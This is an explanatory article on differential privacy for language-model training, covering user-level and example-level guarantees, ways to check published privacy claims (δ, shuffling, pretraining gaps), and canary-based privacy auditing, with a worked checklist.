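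In a live test with 3.5 million phones per group, an English model from the new system matched the existing one on measures such as typing speed. It took three weeks to train instead of two months. Daly and colleagues state the new model's guarantee as ρ = 0.215 in zero-concentrated differential privacy, compared with 0.641 for the existing model. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)), gives ε of at most 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the existing one.

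Google's operators can still see which encrypted uploads enter each round, so the guarantee can't include the privacy benefit of random sampling. Hiding which uploads are used would lower ε without changing the noise, and Daly and colleagues list this as future work.

### What it costs now

Clipping and noise add little to the running time. Chua and colleagues measured a slowdown of 4% to 6% per step for example-level sampling and 6% to 9% for user-level sampling, using LoRA on one GPU. Much of the extra computation comes from large batches. The noise in each update is σC divided by the number of units in the batch, so the most reliable way to reduce its effect is to use more units per batch. McMahan and colleagues, for example, used 5,000 users instead of 100.

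*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a model with one billion parameters, on 465,661 examples from the Enron emails. Each private run took 192 chip-hours (64 chips for three hours). A non-private run on the same data with Gemma 3 12B, which has twelve times as many parameters, took 128 chip-hours.

Model size also affects the noise directly, because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight it trains. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For 350 million weights, it is about 18,700 times σC, while each user contributes at most C. Training fewer weights, as LoRA does, shortens the noise vector. But a larger starting model can still give better results. At ε = 1 on BookSum, GPT-2 large reached a perplexity of about 19.2 with either method, compared with 27.3 for GPT-2 small.

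Researchers are also trying to reduce the computing resources that clipping needs in training methods that update all the weights. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (2026) estimates the length of each example's gradient instead of calculating it exactly. On Llama 3.2 1B with LoRA, using the estimate gave an accuracy within half a percentage point of the exact method's when classifying BBC news articles. *DP-LAC* (2026) adjusts the clipping length automatically during federated fine-tuning of language models, which leaves one fewer setting to tune through repeated runs.

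User-level training has still mostly been done on small models. Gboard's new system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, and Daly and colleagues say that much larger ones may need graphics processors inside the secure hardware. VaultGemma has a billion parameters, but its guarantee covers sequences rather than users. Charles and colleagues used their computing budget to try many settings at 350 million parameters, and left open how either method behaves as models grow.

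## Checking a published privacy claim

Organisations often announce private model training in one line, such as "trained with differential privacy at ε = 8". Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 specialists about what such a line leaves out. The specialists agreed that ε, δ and the unit of privacy are all vital, but real deployments often omit some of them.

### What a complete claim states

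| Item | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|
| ε | A limit so loose that it rules out almost nothing |
| δ | A small ε that depends on a large δ |
| Unit of privacy | Weak protection for people with several records |
| Adjacency | A factor of about two in the strength of ε |
| Contribution bound | A cap that resets every day, or no cap at all |
| Sampling and accounting method | Credit for random sampling that never took place |
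| Data and training stages covered | Unprotected pretraining, trial runs or other releases |

A claim can be valid without a contribution bound, because only example-level sampling needs a cap on each user's records. Readers therefore need to know which method the organisation used.

Near and Darais use a mechanism with a zero-concentrated guarantee of ρ = 0.1 to show how much the choice of δ affects the reported ε. The mechanism's owner can truthfully report ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. Near and Darais advise publishing ρ as well, so that readers can convert it to (ε, δ) themselves. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that DP-SGD raises the same problem.

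Readers also need to know who sees the raw data. *How to DP-fy ML* distinguishes a central guarantee, where people must trust the service provider to add the noise correctly, from a local one, where each device protects its data before sending anything.

### Comparing two claims

Suppose claim A is example-level with ε = 1 and claim B is user-level with ε = 8, both with δ = 10⁻⁶. Claim B gives everybody the same guarantee. Under claim A, the group privacy formula gives each person a guarantee that depends on how many records they have:

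| Records per person | ε under claim A | δ under claim A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 5 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 8 | 1.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 14 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 20 | above 1 |

Claim A protects a person with one record much better than claim B does. For a person with 20 records, claim A's ε rises to 20, far above claim B's 8, and its δ exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep δ at 10⁻⁶ for that person, claim A would need an example-level δ of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

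The claims are harder to compare for numbers of records in between. At five records, claim A has the smaller ε, but its δ is 86 times as large. If both claims come from a single release with Gaussian noise, we can compare their values of μ instead. Claim A then gives more protection to people with up to six records, and claim B to people with seven or more.

Which claim is better also depends on what a person wants to keep secret. If someone with 20 records worries about only one of them, claim A limits what the output reveals about that record to ε = 1. Claim B limits it to ε = 8, which is a weak guarantee, or to 16 if its neighbouring datasets differ only by adding or removing a whole user.

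### Shuffled batches

The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes independent random sampling, but many programs shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) treats these as the two standard sampling methods and shuffling as the one that reflects practice.

Shuffling puts Ana's message in exactly one batch per pass through the data. With random sampling at the matching rate, the message is left out of every batch in about 37% of passes. A privacy accountant that assumes random sampling includes the protection from this chance of being left out, which shuffling doesn't provide.

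According to *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), it had become common to shuffle the data but report ε as if the sampling were random, which can greatly understate the privacy loss when the noise is small. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measured the leakage and found that reported guarantees overstated the protection by up to 4 times, or up to 10 times with two common variations on shuffling. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) still describes many large-scale implementations as favouring shuffling for efficiency.

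The usual sign of a mismatch between training and privacy accounting is a fixed batch size reported next to an ε from an accountant that assumes random sampling. Random batches with an expected size of 64 typically vary by about 8 in either direction. A fixed size is a reason to ask how the batches were sampled, but it doesn't prove a fault, because some software pads random batches to a constant size. Google's JAX-Privacy library, described in *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025), includes such padding.

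### A δ for the wrong unit

Ponomareva and colleagues advise setting δ below 1/n, such as n^−1.1, where n is the number of privacy units. Suppose a company trains on a million messages from 100,000 people, at most 10 each, with an example-level guarantee of (ε, δ) = (1, 10⁻⁸). Multiplying δ by the number of messages gives 0.01, which looks safe. The company then multiplies ε by 10 and announces a user-level guarantee of (10, 10⁻⁸).

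The correct user-level δ is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The product of δ and the number of people should be far below 1, but for 100,000 people it is 13. A user-level claim has this error if its ε is k times the example-level ε but its δ is unchanged.

Choosing δ based on the number of records is harmless if the noise protects whole users directly. There are usually more records than users, so the resulting δ is stricter than necessary.

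### Accounts, pretraining and missing units

A privacy claim about "users" often applies to accounts rather than people. A definition of "user" based on a login, an email address or a device is a sign of this. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a true person-level guarantee would need every example to carry a stable identifier for each real person involved, and such identifiers are essentially never available.

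Private fine-tuning usually starts from a model that was pretrained without differential privacy. If a hospital fine-tunes such a model on Ana's messages at ε = 1, the guarantee covers those messages but not a forum post of hers in the pretraining data, which the model may reproduce. Any claim that names a well-known public model as its starting point needs to be checked for this gap.

A published ε may cover only the final training run. If a team trains ten models on the same private data at ε = 1 each and publishes the best, the composition rule allows a total of up to ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* therefore recommends stating whether the guarantee covers tuning or only a single run. Differentially private statistics also do nothing to reduce the risk from exact totals that the same organisation releases from the same data, as Near and Darais explain.

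The simplest fault in a privacy claim is failing to state the unit of protection. Unclear wording about the unit can mislead even specialists. Dibia and colleagues describe a data release whose wording led researchers to think the guarantee was weaker than it was, until the people behind the release clarified it. Balle and McKenna's announcement of JAX-Privacy explains differential privacy as protecting "a single individual (or example)". That is a fair summary of a library that can do either, but in a claim about one model, the same wording would leave unclear whether the guarantee protects each person's data or only each example.

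### How auditing works

An audit tests a claim by experiment. The auditor plants known data, called canaries, in some training runs and leaves them out of others, then tries to tell from the output which runs contained them. If the test detects the canary in a fraction TPR of the runs that contain it and raises a false alarm in a fraction FPR of the rest, the definition of differential privacy implies

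ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )

If an audit detects the target data in 30% of the runs that included it, and raises a false alarm in 5% of the runs that didn't, then ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8, if δ is negligible. A claim of ε = 1 would then be false, since it allows a detection rate of at most 14% at that false alarm rate. With a limited number of runs, auditors use confidence limits instead of the measured rates, which lowers the bound.

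An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't prove one. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* explains that the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible output, while a test covers only a few. The result also depends heavily on the choice of canaries. In some tests on image classifiers, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) more than doubled the measured lower bound on ε by optimising them.

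Retraining a large model many times takes a lot of compute. Some earlier methods needed thousands of runs, according to *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), while newer ones plant many independent canaries in a single run and guess which ones the training used. Ignoring δ, each guess is right with probability at most 98.2% at ε = 4, the same limit as for an observer who starts at 50%. Even a perfect score on 100 guesses can therefore disprove only claims with ε below about 3.5, at 95% confidence.

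*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) audits an algorithm with a claimed ε of 4, using 200 planted users and 100 guesses. About 53% of the guesses were right, barely better than chance. The same audit got every guess right on a version with no noise, but still couldn't reject the claim. The first result is therefore almost no evidence for the claim, and the paper treats it as no substitute for the mathematical proof.

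### One planted example or a whole planted user

An audit has to plant the same unit that the claim protects. Suppose a vendor claims user-level ε = 1 for a message count released with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, where each person can write up to 20 messages. An auditor who plants one message and accepts 5% false alarms will detect it about 6% of the time. This gives a lower bound on ε of only 0.2, which is consistent with the claim. If the auditor plants all 20 messages of an invented user, the detection rate rises to 64% and the bound to 2.5, which disproves the claim.

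Tests with text that occurs once miss leakage in the same way. Noor and colleagues planted the same 50 secrets in Gemma 2 2B's fine-tuning data at five levels of repetition, without any privacy protection, and tried to extract them:

| Copies of each secret | Secrets extracted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

An auditor who stopped at one copy would have reported that this unprotected model leaked nothing. Google's memorisation test of VaultGemma had a similar weakness, because most of the text in its uniform sample appears only once.

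*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* tests the effect of repetition by planting each canary 1, 3, 10 or 30 times. A language model writes the canaries with unusually random word choices, so the text stands out but still resembles an email. Auditors can repeat this text freely because no real person wrote it, whereas repeating real messages would further expose the people who wrote them. Google's researchers call a good result in such an audit necessary but often insufficient.

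Repeated copies test a shared phone number well, but they don't represent a whole user, whose messages share only a style or a few facts. Testing a user-level claim requires an invented person with a full set of records.

### An audit with planted users

Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, did this at Meta for Private Evolution, a method that produces synthetic text without training a model on private records. A server sends every participating user the same bank of candidate texts. Each user's device finds the five candidates closest to each of the user's records and votes for them. The device clips the user's combined votes to a fixed maximum length, and the server receives only the total across users, with Gaussian noise added. The server keeps the most popular candidates and generates new ones from them.

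The audit used a bank of 8,192 candidates, 64 of which the auditors could replace with texts designed to attract the planted user's votes. That user had 64 records, the most the system accepts. The pool held 1,000 other people, and each person, including the planted user, had a 10% chance of taking part in a given release. Aketi and colleagues simulated a million releases with the planted user in the pool and a million without. The accounting gave a user-level guarantee of ε = 1.695 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for one release.

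The audit ran eight attacks on two datasets, Yelp reviews and Sentiment140 (tweets). The table gives 95%-confidence lower bounds on ε for three of the attacks. Each bound is the highest among five planted users, after correcting for the five tests.

| Planted user's records | Texts added to the bank | Yelp | Sentiment140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real user's | None | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| A real user's | Paraphrases that attract this user and few others | 0.56 | 0.68 |
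| Random strings | Random strings that attract the most votes | 1.11 | 1.09 |

An appendix gives 0.48 instead of 0.25 for the first attack on Sentiment140, so the smaller figures deserve some caution. Random strings worked best because no real person's records resemble them, so the planted user's votes are not mixed with anyone else's. With real text, other people vote for the same candidates, which helps hide the planted user.

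Aketi and colleagues conclude that attacks with natural text realise only a small part of the permitted privacy loss, but this depends on the bank of candidates. When they used three public examples to guide the generation of candidates, the best paraphrase attack on Sentiment140 reached 0.93, more than half the theoretical limit.

The remaining gap between 1.11 and 1.695 comes mostly from the limited number of releases, so it is only weak evidence of more privacy than claimed. Even an ideal planted user, whose votes moved the total as far as clipping allows, would on average yield a bound of only about 1.0 from a million releases of each kind. Taking the best of five would raise it to about 1.1, the same as the random strings achieved. The strongest evidence comes from very rare outputs. At the threshold needed to show the full 1.695, a million releases would produce only about eight false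 alarms, too few to measure a rate precisely.

### A checklist

1. Write down ε, δ, the unit and the adjacency. If the unit is missing, assume it is one record.
2. Multiply δ by the number of units. The result should be far below 1.
3. Pick a person with many records or several accounts, and convert both ε and δ for that person.
4. Find the contribution bound, and check whether it ever resets.
5. Compare the way the software formed batches with what the accounting assumes.
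6. List every use of the data, including pretraining, tuning and other releases, and mark which ones ε covers.
7. If there was an audit, check what the auditors planted, how many times, and whether the test could have failed.

A claim that Noor and colleagues published in November 2026 is a good test case. They wrote in their abstract that DP-SGD "at ε=5 produces zero observed extraction through 50× repetition".

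The abstract gives only ε. The training description also includes δ = 10⁻⁵ and per-example gradient clipping, so the unit of privacy is one example, but it doesn't specify the adjacency relation. The fine-tuning data had 83,450 examples, including the planted copies. Multiplying that number by δ gives 0.83, which fails the second check.

The experiment deliberately repeated secrets, so it had no contribution bound. Even a secret with only two copies has a guarantee as weak as (10, 1.5 × 10⁻³). Training used a batch size of 64 and added noise with Opacus, a common library for private training. It is unclear from the description whether 64 was a fixed size or the average size of random batches, so the fifth check remains unresolved.

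The ε covers one fine-tuning run. It doesn't cover the ordinary pretraining that three of the four models had, or the several training configurations the researchers compared before the final runs.

The audit is better than most. It planted secrets up to 50 times, and the same attack succeeded on unprotected models, which shows that it could detect leaks. A second test, which tried to tell planted secrets from unused ones, did no better than chance on the privately trained models. But private training also made the models much less capable. On a language test with three possible answers, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, which is no better than guessing. The models may have learned too little from the data to leak much.

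These gaps matter less in an experiment with planted secrets than in a product. If a hospital published the same figures for a model fine-tuned on patients' messages, an observer could still go from 50% to 99.3% sure that a particular message was in the data under the single-message guarantee, and a patient with four messages would have no guarantee.
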